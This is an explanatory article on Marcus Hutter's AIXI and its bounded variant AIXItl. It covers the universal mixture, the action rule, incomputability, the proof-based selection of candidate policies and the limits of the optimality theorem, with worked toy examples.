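# AIXItl: how the bounded version of AIXI works, and whether it can reason about its own program

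## AIXI and the reason for a bounded version

AIXItl is an algorithm for a general-purpose artificial agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it as a computable substitute for AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns from experience and acts to collect as much reward as it can. No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. AIXItl works within limits on computing time (the t in its name) and program length (the l).

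Hutter introduced both models in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wrote their names as AIξ and AIξ^tl, and the "XI" comes from the Greek letter xi. A shorter account followed that December in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, and a full book in 2005, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. His gentler introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), began as a technical report and became a chapter in a Springer volume in 2007. The most recent textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, covers the prerequisites more slowly than the 2005 book and adds work from the two decades since.

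### The cycle of action and percept

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle k the agent sends out an action a_k, which might be a limb movement or a chess move. The environment then returns a percept e_k, made up of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward r_k, which is a number. Then cycle k+1 begins. (Hutter's early papers write y_k for the action and x_k for the percept.)

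The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule, or a program computing that rule, that maps each history to the next action. The environment can also be a program. Given the actions up to a_k, it prints the percepts up to e_k without knowing what the agent will do later. So far the agent and the environment are symmetric, except that each has its own working memory. Reward breaks the symmetry because the environment supplies it. Hutter's reason for this choice is that people will eventually be part of the environment and will want to decide what counts as good.

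The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards up to some last cycle m, the horizon. In a series of chess games where the only reward is a 1 for each win, an agent that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to prefer a good opening to a bad one.

Most practical reinforcement learning methods assume that the world has a manageable number of states, which the agent will visit repeatedly. AIXI instead treats the entire history as its state, so no state ever occurs twice. Its requirements are more modest: finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded rewards and, in the simplest version, a finite lifetime.

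### The universal mixture

If the agent knew the environment program, it could find the best policy by search alone. AIXI is for the case where the agent doesn't know the program. To handle this case, Hutter used a general method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting a sequence of data from an unknown source.

Solomonoff's method combines two old pieces of advice. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam recommended preferring the simple ones. Hutter's course slides, also called *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone continues it with 5, but the formula i^4 − 10i^3 + 35i^2 − 49i + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4, and its next value is 29. The method keeps the formula because it fits the data, but gives it a low weight because it takes longer to write down.

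How long an environment is to write down is measured by the number of bits in a program that produces it on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of n bits gets the weight 2^-n, the chance that n flips of a fair coin would spell it out, so each extra bit halves the weight. Choosing a different universal machine would change the lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the environment.

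The universal mixture, ξ, adds these weights up. How probable is a given run of percepts in response to a given run of actions? As probable as the combined weight of the programs that would have produced it:

    ξ(e_1 … e_k | a_1 … a_k) = sum of 2^-length(q) over all programs q that answer a_1 … a_k with e_1 … e_k

In a toy case, there are two buttons, left and right, and only three environment programs. (Real ones would be far longer, and there would be infinitely many.) The agent presses left in cycle 1 and receives a reward of 1.

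| Program | Length | What it does | Weight | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | Reward 0 for either button | 1/8 | 73% | 0% |
| B | 5 bits | Reward 1 for left, 0 for right | 1/32 | 18% | 67% |
| C | 6 bits | Reward 1 for either button in cycle 1; from then on 1 for right, 0 for left | 1/64 | 9% | 33% |

Program A had the largest weight because it was the shortest, but it would have printed a 0, so this one percept rules it out permanently. B and C both fit the percept, so their weights stay the same and their shares of the remaining total grow. AIXI does all its learning by discarding programs that contradict the history and dividing its belief among the rest in proportion to their original weights. Random environments need no separate treatment, since a noisy environment behaves like a mixture of deterministic ones.

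Solomonoff's convergence result is a good reason to trust the mixture as a predictor. He showed that if a computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the total squared error over all time is finite. The result carries over to an agent that acts, but only for the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. The mixture may stay wrong forever about what would follow the actions it never takes.

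### AIXI's action rule

AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal mixture. Write h for the history before cycle k. The action AIXI takes is then

    a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_k … e_m | h, a_k … a_m)

For each action available now, AIXI goes through every percept that might come back, then every action it could take next, and so on until cycle m. It adds up the rewards along each branch. Working back from the ends of the branches, it averages over percepts according to their probability under ξ and maximises over actions. It then takes the action with the highest value. Textbooks call this procedure expectimax. It is related to the minimax search in chess programs, but it takes an average where minimax assumes the opponent's best reply.

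The order of the operations matters, as the two-button example shows. Suppose the agent lives for three cycles and has just received its first reward, so that B has two thirds of the belief and C one third. Pressing left again earns a reward with probability 2/3. The result of either press will reveal which program is the true one, so in cycle 3 the agent can press the correct button and be sure of a reward. Left is therefore worth 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, and right is worth 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance could expect at most 4/3. The difference arises because the inner maximum comes after the sum over percepts, so the agent's choice in cycle 3 can depend on what it learned in cycle 2.

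Because of that inner maximum, AIXI evaluates a_k on the assumption that the same rule, with the same mixture, will choose a_{k+1} and every later action up to the horizon. The formula has no branch in which another program chooses. This assumption is harmless when the last cycle m is fixed, because the agent will choose as it planned. But if the horizon moves forward with each cycle, the agent at k+1 maximises over a different stretch of time and may abandon the plan it made at k.

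"Best" here means best on average under ξ, so AIXI can still fail in some environments. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward in every later cycle and action 0 leads to none; in the other, the reverse is true. If an agent has no hint about which world it is in, whichever action it picks will leave it without any later reward in one of the two. No other agent could avoid this either, so it isn't a defect of AIXI in particular.

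### Why no program can compute AIXI

AIXI is incomputable because no computer can calculate the mixture ξ exactly. To do so, it would have to run every environment program on the agent's actions and check which ones reproduce the history. Some of these programs loop forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can distinguish an endless loop from a slow calculation (this is Turing's halting problem). A computer can therefore raise its estimate of ξ each time another program reproduces the history, but it can't calculate how much weight remains to be added.

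Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine fixes the program lengths. This holds both for a finite lifetime and for an infinite one in which later rewards count for less. The proof supposes that AIXI is computable and places it in an environment that simulates it. In the finite case, the result means that no program can take the lifetime as input and work out the best policy. For any particular lifetime, a program containing the best policy does exist, because there are only finitely many histories to provide for and the policy is therefore a finite lookup table.

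AIXI might still be limit-computable, which is a weaker property than being computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter's 2005 book put AIXI's actions in this class. Leike and Hutter found that the matter is less simple, partly because two actions can have exactly the same value. The estimates of their values can then keep overtaking each other, and it is harder to establish that two values are equal than to establish which is larger when they differ. An agent with a finite lifetime avoids this problem and is limit-computable if it only has to come within some small margin of the optimum. With an infinite lifetime and the 2005 book's definition of value, allowing a margin doesn't make the agent limit-computable on some universal machines. It does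 if the definition also counts rewards from environments that come to an end.

None of this would be much use to an agent that has to act immediately. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical value.

### What a computable version has to deliver

One way to reduce AIXI's computation is to keep its planning but leave out of the mixture every environment program that is too long or too slow. Hutter considered such an agent, here called a bounded-mixture agent, and was not satisfied with it. Given much more time, it is superior to agents that plan by brute force within the same limits, but those agents can be weak. For example, a chess player that searches by brute force in a reasonable time plays very badly, so good chess programs take shortcuts. A useful bounded version of AIXI should also compete with these programs and with any others that act well, whatever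 method they use.

So the bounded agent has to be compared with policies. Suppose that some program of length l, computing for at most time t in each cycle, behaves intelligently. Anyone who thinks AI is possible on a computer accepts this for some l and t. The bounded agent should do at least as well as that program and every other program within the same limits, even if nobody knows which program is the intelligent one.

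Ideally it would also need no more time than t itself. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, and aims for one that takes a constant multiple of t. The constant is 2^l, roughly the number of programs to consider, because the agent runs all of them in every cycle and uses the best output. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. The approach is hopeless in practice, since even if l is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, 2^l is about 10^301. But the constant is finite and doesn't grow over the agent's lifetime.

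The bounded agent still has to choose the best of its 2^l outputs. Hutter offers a natural standard for comparing policies. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected future reward under the universal mixture ξ is at least as high. AIXI ranks highest by this standard by construction. But no computer can calculate ξ, so the bounded agent must choose in limited time without being able to measure how good any output is. AIXItl therefore has each candidate program estimate its own future reward, and it admits only programs for which it has found a proof that the estimate is never too high.

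## How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter considered the bounded-mixture agent and set it aside, and its weakness explains why AIXItl is designed as it is. Other writers have also called this agent AIXItl, so the two are easy to confuse.

### The bounded-mixture agent

The universal mixture ξ contains infinitely many environment programs, some of which never finish. A limit l on length leaves finitely many of them, and a limit t on running time stops the ones that would loop forever. The bounded mixture is then

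    ξ_tl(e_1 … e_k | a_1 … a_k) = sum of 2^-length(ρ) · ρ(e_1 … e_k | a_1 … a_k)
                                  over all ρ with length ≤ l and running time ≤ t

Each ρ is an environment program that outputs the probability of a sequence of percepts instead of the percepts themselves. Shorter programs still get larger weights. As l and t grow without limit, the bounded mixture approaches ξ. The bounded-mixture agent replaces ξ with ξ_tl in AIXI's action rule and otherwise plans exactly as AIXI does.

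This agent is sensible if some program within the limits describes the real environment well enough. Hutter thinks many problems meet this condition, such as minimising a function that is quick to evaluate or classifying examples from a simple source. Strategy games are harder because the environment includes the opponent, and a strong opponent may be a long, slow program. He also mentions the chemistry of biomolecules, which takes a lot of computation to predict.

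The cost comes from the planning. Suppose there are A possible actions, E possible percepts and d cycles left to the horizon. The tree of possible futures then has A^d · E^d branches, and the agent needs a probability for each. For this it runs up to 2^l environment programs for up to t steps, so the cost per cycle is of the order

    A^d · E^d · 2^l · t

With ten actions, ten percepts and twenty cycles to go, there are 10^40 branches before the agent has run a single environment program.

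An agent that already knew the environment program and planned with the same tree would need A^d · E^d · t computation time. The bounded-mixture agent needs 2^l times as much, but Hutter expects it to outperform every planner of this kind within the limits, even though it starts without knowing which environment it is in.

This is formally the type of result he wanted, since a single agent beats a class of others while taking a constant factor more time. But the others are all brute-force planners, like the weak chess player mentioned earlier, so beating them would mean little even without the slowdown of 2^l. The comparison excludes strong chess programs, because they don't consist of a description of the opponent plus an exhaustive search.

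Predicting a binary sequence is an exception. The predictor looks only one cycle ahead and chooses between two actions, so the tree has four branches and planning takes almost no computation. The best prediction follows directly from the probabilities. Here the bounded mixture competes with every predictor of length l that takes at most half of t, provided that the predictor computes each prediction without reusing earlier calculations. Hutter doubts that any AI system of practical interest works this way. In the conference version of his shorter account, he writes that time-limited versions of ξ are suitable for sequence prediction but fail for AIXI.

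### Two agents under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry on AIXItl in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, defines AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t. These hypotheses are guesses about the environment, so this is the bounded-mixture agent. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes AIXItl in the same way, with 2^l candidate programs for the environment and a timeout for each.

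Hutter's notation may have contributed to confusion between two agents. He used the symbol AIξ^tl for the bounded-mixture agent in his April 2000 report and for the agent that searches for proofs in his December 2000 paper. The 2007 paper uses the name AIXItl only for the agent that searches for proofs.

Confusing the two definitions can also affect arguments about AIXItl. Katayama proposes an agent called UCAI, whose environment programs are written in languages where every program finishes. UCAI therefore needs no timeout for these programs, and it doesn't limit their length. Katayama concludes that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl. This may be true of the bounded-mixture agent, but the AIXItl that Hutter adopted doesn't limit the length or running time of environments, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The two definitions also differ in what they imply about an agent's knowledge of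 its own program.

### Candidate programs and their claims

AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. Its candidate programs have to be short and fast, but they can choose actions by any method. One candidate might contain a chess engine, another a table of reflexes, and a third a small-scale version of AIXI's planning. Hutter calls the bounded-mixture agent a "weighted majority" method because every environment program influences the decision in proportion to its weight. AIXItl is a "best vote" method, in which a single candidate program determines the action in each cycle.

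Which candidate should it be? Ideally, the one with the highest expected future reward under ξ. For a candidate program p and a history h before cycle k, Hutter defines this value as

    V(p, h) = sum of 2^-length(q) · (r_k + … + r_m)
              over all environment programs q that fit h,
              where r_k … r_m are the rewards q returns if p chooses every action from cycle k on

Strictly speaking, this is a weighted sum, not an average. An average would require dividing by the total weight of the environment programs that fit the history. Hutter leaves out the division because the divisor is the same for every candidate and so can't change their order. Leaving it out also lets a computer approximate the best attainable value from below, by adding up environment programs as it finds them. As a result, the values are tiny, and they tend to shrink further as a lengthening history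 rules out more programs.

No computer can calculate V(p, h) exactly, for the same reason that none can calculate AIXI's actions. Hutter decides against ranking the candidates by the bounded mixture instead, because he considers computable versions of ξ too crude for this, given the time available. He also wants a standard that approaches the true value as the limits rise, so that the agent will approach AIXI.

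Hutter's solution is to have each candidate program estimate its own value. In every cycle, the program outputs an action and a number w_k, its claimed value. This number is the program's prediction of the reward it will earn from cycle k on if it chooses all the actions. The program has t steps per cycle to compute both outputs and can divide the steps between them in any way.

A candidate can also save intermediate results from one cycle to the next. A chess program, for instance, could continue the analysis it began on the previous move. The limit of t steps applies to each cycle separately, so over many cycles a program may do far more than t steps of work on one problem.

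### Programs that would have acted differently

Only the winning candidate's action reaches the environment, so every other candidate must continue from a history that may include actions it would not have taken. Hutter calls a program inconsistent with a history if, given the same percepts, it would have acted differently at some point.

For AIXI, leaving out inconsistent programs makes no difference. For every inconsistent program, another program takes the actual past actions and then does exactly what the first would do from now on. But the second program may have to store the past actions in its code, which can make it longer than l. With a limit on length, leaving out inconsistent programs can therefore make a difference.

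Many candidates would probably have acted differently from AIXItl in earlier cycles. AIXItl may follow one candidate in cycle 1, another in cycle 2 and a third in cycle 3, and after a few hundred cycles there may be no candidate that would have taken all the same actions. A program that would have opened a chess game with a different pawn may still be the best one for the endgame, so AIXItl compares all its candidates in every cycle, whatever they would have done before.

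This requires a small change to the input. A consistent program can reconstruct its past actions from the percepts, because it would have taken those actions itself. An inconsistent program can't, so AIXItl supplies the actual actions along with the percepts. The result is what Hutter calls an extended chronological program:

    p(h) = w_1 a'_1 w_2 a'_2 … w_k a'_k

Here a'_1 to a'_k are the actions that p proposes, which may differ from the actions a_1 to a_{k-1} recorded in h. "Chronological" means that the program must output its claim w_k and its proposed action a'_k before it reads anything from cycle k. It then reads the action AIXItl took and the percept that came back.

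The program's claim in cycle k takes the actual history as given, including any mistakes by other candidates, and covers only the reward the program could still get by choosing the actions from that cycle on.

### Valid approximations

If AIXItl simply followed the highest claim, a program of a few bytes that always printed an enormous number would win every cycle. Among all the programs up to length l there are bound to be some like this. Hutter therefore admits only candidates that never overrate themselves. He calls such a program a valid approximation and writes the condition as VA(p):

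    VA(p) is true if w_k ≤ V(p, h) for every cycle k and every history h before cycle k

For a program to be a valid approximation, its estimate must never exceed its own expected future reward under ξ after any history, including histories that will never occur. A program that gave accurate estimates for a million cycles and then overestimated after one unusual sequence of percepts would not be valid.

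The condition allows a program's claim to be lower than the reward it would earn, but not higher. The only disadvantage of a low claim is that the program may lose to one with a higher claim. A program whose claim is always 0 is a valid approximation however badly it acts, because rewards can't be negative.

A candidate can choose a w_k that is provably no greater than V(p, h), even though no computer can calculate V(p, h), because it needs only a lower bound. Suppose the candidate has found a 20-bit environment program that fits the history and would give it a total reward of 3. The candidate's value is then at least 3 · 2^-20, since all the other environment programs, including those that nobody has examined, can only add to this. Each further program that the candidate finds to fit the history allows it to raise w_k.

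The argument depends on Hutter's assumption that rewards are never negative. If an unexamined environment program could impose a large penalty, no finite search of this kind would give a safe lower bound. Katayama observes that only AIXItl requires this assumption. A bounded-mixture agent wouldn't need it, because it sums over a finite list of environments and can include penalties as easily as rewards.

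Hutter argues that the condition still allows programs whose claims come as close as one likes to the best attainable value. He describes a series of candidates p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on. Candidate p_i searches through environment programs for i steps, then outputs the best action it has found and the value it has established up to that point. All the candidates are provably valid approximations, and for any given history their claims rise towards the value of AIXI's own policy as i increases. How large i has to be depends on the history, so no single candidate is good enough for every cycle, but AIXItl can change candidates from one cycle to the next.

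A candidate can often do better than to run environment programs one by one. Suppose the shortest program that fits the history calculates the digits of π so slowly that it would take far longer than t, while a much longer program produces the same digits quickly. If the slow program has 100 bits and the fast one 1,000, the slow one has 2^900 times the weight. A candidate that ran only the fast program and counted only its weight could claim only a tiny value. But if it can also prove that the two programs always give the same output, it can run the fast one and count the weight of the slow one. Hutter points out that a method based on proofs can therefore give high lower bounds without running the short, slow programs that contribute most of the value. The bounded mixture would leave out the slow program and give the fast one only its own tiny weight.

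### Why the proof has to come first

AIXItl can't find out which programs are valid approximations by watching them. A program's claim about its expected reward is about an average over all environments, but the agent sees only one, so an accurate claim can be followed by no reward and a wildly inflated claim by a large one. The agent also can't try every history, and no general procedure can decide whether VA(p) is true by analysing the program's code.

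A proof avoids these difficulties because it is finite and a computer can check it mechanically. It is a list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. Hutter assumes a formal system that can express statements about Turing machines, and he admits a candidate program p only if VA(p) has a proof in that system. One such proof covers every claim the program will ever make.

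This requirement seems too strict. For a chess program, it would mean proving before the first move that the program's estimates will never be too high in any position. Hutter discusses an alternative in which the program checks its estimate in each cycle. It might prove that this one estimate isn't too high, or calculate the estimate by a method that obviously gives a lower bound. Whenever it can't justify a positive number, it outputs 0.

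A program that checks its claims in each cycle is easy to prove valid in advance, because the proof only has to show from the code that the program never outputs a positive claim without having justified it. Checking in each cycle is therefore a special case of proving validity in advance, and AIXItl needs no separate rule for it. Any method of choosing actions can be included if it is combined with a suitable checker, though the checking uses some of the same t steps.

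### The nine steps

The algorithm has three settings: the maximum length l of a candidate program, its maximum running time t per cycle, and the maximum length l_P of a proof. Hutter describes the algorithm in nine steps, the first four of which happen once, before the agent acts.

1. Generate every string of l_P bits and read each one as a proof in the formal system. Keep the strings that prove VA(p) for some program p, and keep those programs.
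2. Discard every program longer than l.
3. Put a time limit on the programs that remain. If a program outputs its claim and its action within t steps, leave it alone. If not, stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action. Call the resulting set of programs P.
4. Set k to 1 and start the first cycle.

The other five make up one cycle of the agent's life.

5. Run every program in P on the history so far, and write all their outputs on a separate tape where the environment can't read them.
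6. Select the program with the highest claimed value w_k.
7. Output that program's action as a_k.
8. Receive the percept e_k from the environment.
9. Add 1 to k and go back to step 5.

Steps 5 to 9 form AIXItl's outer loop, which repeats every cycle. Neither the loop nor P changes during the agent's life. After step 3, AIXItl admits no new candidates and looks for no new proofs. It learns only through the candidates, which receive the growing history and can adapt their actions and claims to it.

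The search in step 1 is blind. AIXItl doesn't try to construct proofs cleverly, and nearly all the strings are gibberish. The proofs have to be longer than the programs, because a proof of VA(p) ends with a statement that must contain p. Step 2 is therefore needed, because with a large l_P the search will also find valid approximations longer than l.

In step 5, AIXItl adds the latest action and percept to each candidate program's input and lets the program continue from where it stopped. The candidates that lost the previous cycle run too, since any of them might win this one. In step 6, AIXItl compares the candidates afresh and can follow a different program than before, even though every claim refers to the reward the program would get if AIXItl kept following it up to the horizon.

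The 2007 paper assigns a claim of 0 to a program that runs out of time, while Hutter's conference version assigns minus infinity. With 0, such a program ties with every program that finished and claimed 0. If no program makes a positive claim in some cycle, AIXItl may then take an arbitrary action even though another program proposed a sensible one. With minus infinity, a program that finishes always beats one that doesn't.

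Hutter thinks this procedure resembles human thinking. A person reacting to something considers several possibilities, estimates the consequences of each as well as time allows, and picks the one that seems best. Unlike AIXItl, people don't prove their estimates rigorously or go through every possible behaviour up to a certain length. Hutter regards AIXItl as inferior to human thinking in the computing time it needs, but not in the quality of its actions.

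### One cycle by hand

In the two-button example, the agent lives for three cycles. In cycle 1 it pressed left and received a reward of 1. Two environment programs fit this history. Program B, with weight 1/32, rewards left in every cycle. Program C, with weight 1/64, rewards right from cycle 2 on. If we treat these two programs as the whole of ξ, the true values are easy to calculate.

In cycle 2, there are three programs to consider, all shorter than l. "Always left" presses left in every cycle, and "Always right" presses right. "Planner" presses left in cycle 2, then uses whether it got a reward to choose the correct button in cycle 3.

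| Program | Reward if B is true | Reward if C is true | True value | Its own claim | Claim AIXItl compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 2 | 2/64 | 10/64 | None (no proof) |
| Planner | 2 | 1 | 5/64 | 5/64 | 0 (out of time) |
| Always left | 2 | 0 | 4/64 | 3/64 | 3/64 |

The true value of Always left, for example, is 2 · 1/32 + 0 · 1/64, which is 4/64.

The program "Always right" claims five times its true value. VA(p) is therefore false for this program, so a sound formal system cannot prove it, and step 1 removed the program before the agent's life began. If the program had remained, AIXItl would have selected it for its claim of 10/64. Step 1 would also have removed a program with an accurate claim if the shortest proof of VA(p) for that program were longer than l_P.

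Planner passed step 1 because its claims are never too high. It is the best of the three, and its claim is exactly right. But it works out its claim by going through everything that could happen in the two remaining cycles, which takes more than t steps. So AIXItl stops it, sets its claim to 0 and gives it an arbitrary action, for example right.

That leaves Always left, with a claim of 3/64. This is lower than the true value, which the rules allow. It is the highest claim AIXItl compares, so AIXItl presses left.

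Suppose that C is the true environment. The reward is 0, which rules out B. In cycle 3, Always left can earn no further reward, so the most it can validly claim is 0. Planner now has only one cycle to evaluate, so it finishes in time. It proposes right and claims 1/64, which is the weight of C times a reward of 1. AIXItl follows Planner, presses right and gets the reward.

Planner won even though it was inconsistent with the history. In cycle 2, AIXItl had assigned it the arbitrary action "right", but the agent pressed left. A rule that admitted only consistent programs would have excluded Planner from cycle 3.

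Taken literally, the steps allow AIXItl to accept a claim that is valid only if the program runs without a time limit. The proof in step 1 is about the program as written, and AIXItl doesn't apply the limit t until step 3. A program could quickly make a high claim in cycle 2 based on a calculation it will do in cycle 3, even if that calculation takes much longer than t. AIXItl would then stop the calculation in cycle 3, and the reward might never come. This problem doesn't affect programs that always finish within t, which are the only ones the optimality theorem compares with AIXItl. Requiring a proof about the program with its time limit already in place could fix it.

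### What the limits apply to

Both of the agents that go by the name AIXItl have limits l and t, but the limits apply to different things.

| | Bounded-mixture agent | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| What l and t limit | Environment programs | Candidate programs, which are policies |
| Environments that count | Those within l and t | All environment programs in ξ |
| How it finds an action | Works through the tree of futures | Follows the highest claim among programs with a proof |
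| Order of the cost per cycle | A^d · E^d · 2^l · t | 2^l · t |
| Use of proofs | None | All proofs up to length l_P, before cycle 1 |

AIXItl's computation time per cycle doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon because the outer loop doesn't search the tree of possible futures. A candidate may search part of the tree if it has time, or it may find a good action another way.

The second row of the table matters most when the real environment is complicated. Suppose l is 1,000 bits and the shortest program for the real environment is 2,000 bits. The bounded mixture gives this program a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. The agent may still do adequately if a shorter program approximates the environment fairly well. But if the history contradicts every program within the limits, the bounded mixture is zero for every possible future, and the agent cannot use it to plan.

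In ξ, the same environment program has a weight of 2^-2000. This is tiny, but it can become a large share of the remaining weight as shorter programs fail to match the history. A candidate program of 1,000 bits is too short to store the environment program in its own code, but it may be able to reconstruct that program on its work tape from its observations, then count that program's weight towards its claim. If the environment program is slow, the candidate may be able to prove something about the rewards without running it.

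The limits on candidates and proofs restrict how much of ξ a claim can take into account. A program has only t steps to work out its future rewards, so it may have to claim far less than its true value. VA(p) doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that a claim isn't too high.

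## What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter's case for AIXItl rests on one result, Theorem 14 of the 2007 paper. It compares AIXItl with every program p that meets three conditions:

- p is at most l bits long.
- p takes at most t steps in each cycle.
- VA(p), the statement that p never overrates itself, has a proof of at most l_P bits.

The conclusion is that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such p. "Effectively" is a technical term here, which Hutter defines by comparing claimed values:

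    p is effectively at least as intelligent as p' if
    w_k(p, h) ≥ w_k(p', h) for every cycle k and every history h before cycle k

A single history in which p' claims more rules out the ranking, even if that history will never occur. Many pairs of programs therefore cannot be ranked against each other. For example, one might claim more in chess openings and the other in endgames.

AIXItl ranks at least as high as every program p that meets the conditions. The proof is so short that Hutter just calls the theorem easy to see. Step 1 of the algorithm tries every possible proof, so it finds the proof for p. Steps 2 and 3 leave p unchanged because it is within the limits. p is therefore among the programs that AIXItl compares in every cycle. AIXItl takes the highest of their claims as its own, so its claim is at least as high as p's.

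### What it costs

The theorem also bounds three resource requirements. The O in each bound means that a constant factor is left out. The values in the last column omit these factors and use l = 100, t = 10^9 and l_P = 1,000.

| Cost | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | O(log(l · t · l_P)) | About 47 bits, plus fixed code |
| Setup time, before cycle 1 | O(l_P² · 2^l_P) | About 10^307 steps |
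| Time per cycle | O(2^l · t) | About 10^39 steps |

AIXItl's own program is short because it contains only the fixed procedure and the three settings, and writing down a number n takes about log n bits. But the theorem doesn't bound the memory AIXItl uses. After the setup, it may have to store about 10^30 candidate programs and their work tapes.

A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 trillion years for one cycle. The setup would take far longer, because AIXItl checks 2^1000 strings and each check takes about l_P² steps. The agent would have to run for about 10^268 cycles to match the time spent on setup.

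Hutter lists this among the theorem's limitations. The total time grows only in proportion to the number of cycles, but for any realistic lifetime the setup is by far the larger part. Choosing a small l_P doesn't help, because the proofs have to be longer than the programs. The settings in the example are too low to be useful, because 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text, and 1,000 bits would hardly be enough to write down the statement VA(p), let alone prove it.

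In theory, AIXItl could break RSA encryption. Anyone who can split RSA's large public number into its two prime factors can read the messages, but nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer. Hutter remarks that AIXItl could find the factors once and for all if it had enough setup time, though no practical amount would be enough. One way would be a brute-force search over programs. If the public number has 2,048 bits, each prime has about 1,024, so with l somewhat larger than that, one of the candidate programs already contains one of the primes. That program can confirm the prime with a single division and then decrypt the messages quickly.

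### Claims are not rewards

Summaries of the theorem tend to overstate it. In the abstract of his December 2000 paper, Hutter called the agent "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent", and the description of his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeats this. One problem is that "space" suggests memory, but l limits only the length of a program, and a 100-bit program can fill a great deal of memory in t steps. The 2007 abstract replaces "space l" with "length l" and "superior" with "effectively more intelligent". This wording is closer to the theorem, but only for readers who know the definition of "effectively".

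The more serious problem is that the theorem ranks programs by the reward they claim, and these claims can be far too low. Suppose a superb chess program keeps within the limits but doesn't estimate its future reward. The theorem would cover it if we made it claim 0 in every position, which is always valid. But the theorem would then guarantee only that AIXItl's claim is at least 0. AIXItl may choose the moves of a much weaker program instead, because that program has a provable claim slightly above 0.

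Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims, and that some programs may act well but take far too long to justify what they do. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without any process of justification, but he concedes that the justification might not translate into a good estimate of V(p, h) in a reasonable time. The concession matters more than the doubt for the chess program, because its reasons for a move concern the position on the board, whereas w_k has to be a lower bound on a sum over all the environment programs that fit the history.

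Hutter notes that there may be efficient programs for which VA(p) is true but has no proof in the formal system, or none of l_P bits or less. AIXItl excludes these programs before it compares the values that programs claim. A higher l_P would admit some programs whose proofs are too long, but none that lack a proof entirely, and each extra bit roughly doubles the setup time.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the best agent only on average under its prior weights. Theorem 14 doesn't guarantee even this for AIXItl, because it contains no statement about AIXItl's own expected reward.

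The weights depend on the choice of universal machine and can also be badly misleading. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case from Leike and Hutter's work, the "dogmatic prior", in which AIXI starts with a strong belief that it will receive no further reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It may then keep to that policy forever and never discover that the belief is false. A candidate program in AIXItl could use these weights to make a claim that is valid but just as misleading. One remedy for AIXI is deliberate exploration. For instance, the agent can pick an environment at random according to its beliefs and act for a while as if it were the real one.

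### When AIXItl replaces a candidate

Each candidate's claim is about V(p, h), which is defined as if the candidate will choose every action up to the horizon. If AIXItl switches to another candidate in cycle k+1, the claim that won cycle k describes a course of action that AIXItl is no longer following.

Suppose the agent owns an uncut gemstone. It can sell the stone in any cycle for a reward of 3, or spend three cycles cutting it and receive 10 at the end. There are no other rewards, and all the environment programs that fit the history agree on the prices. If we set the combined weight of these programs to 1, the true values equal the rewards.

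Two candidates matter. "Cutter" would cut the stone and earn 10. "Seller" would sell it immediately.

| | Cycle k | Cycle k+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter's true value | 10 | 10 |
| Cutter's claim | 9 | 2 |
| Seller's true value | 3 | 3 |
| Seller's claim | 3 | 3 |
| AIXItl's claim | 9 | 3 |
| AIXItl's action | Cut | Sell |

In cycle k, AIXItl follows Cutter and makes the first cut. The camera image of the cut surface takes longer to analyse, so in cycle k+1 Cutter can justify a claim of only 2 within its t steps. Seller claims 3, so AIXItl follows Seller and sells the half-finished stone for a reward of 3. It would have earned 10 if it had kept following Cutter.

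None of this contradicts the theorem. AIXItl claimed at least as much as Cutter in both cycles, 9 against 9 and then 3 against 2, so it still ranks at least as high, even though Cutter would have earned over three times as much. Cutter also satisfied VA(p) throughout, since neither of its claims was too high. But AIXItl claimed 9 in cycle k and earned 3, so it is not a valid approximation. Hutter says that his order reflects the quality of the programs' actions when it is restricted to valid approximations, which excludes AIXItl in this case.

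The gemstone case follows from the definitions, but Hutter does not discuss it. His closest point is that candidates must be able to continue strategies that other programs began. A program may steer the environment towards situations that suit its own abilities, and a newcomer might then be able to replace it only between loosely connected episodes. For example, it is usually very hard to take over another player's chess game halfway through, but easy to put in a better player for the next game. Hutter therefore expects little trouble in environments that divide into separate episodes. He is concerned that a newcomer may be unable to carry on, whereas Seller can carry on and wins because Cutter's claim has fallen, even though Cutter's prospects are no worse.

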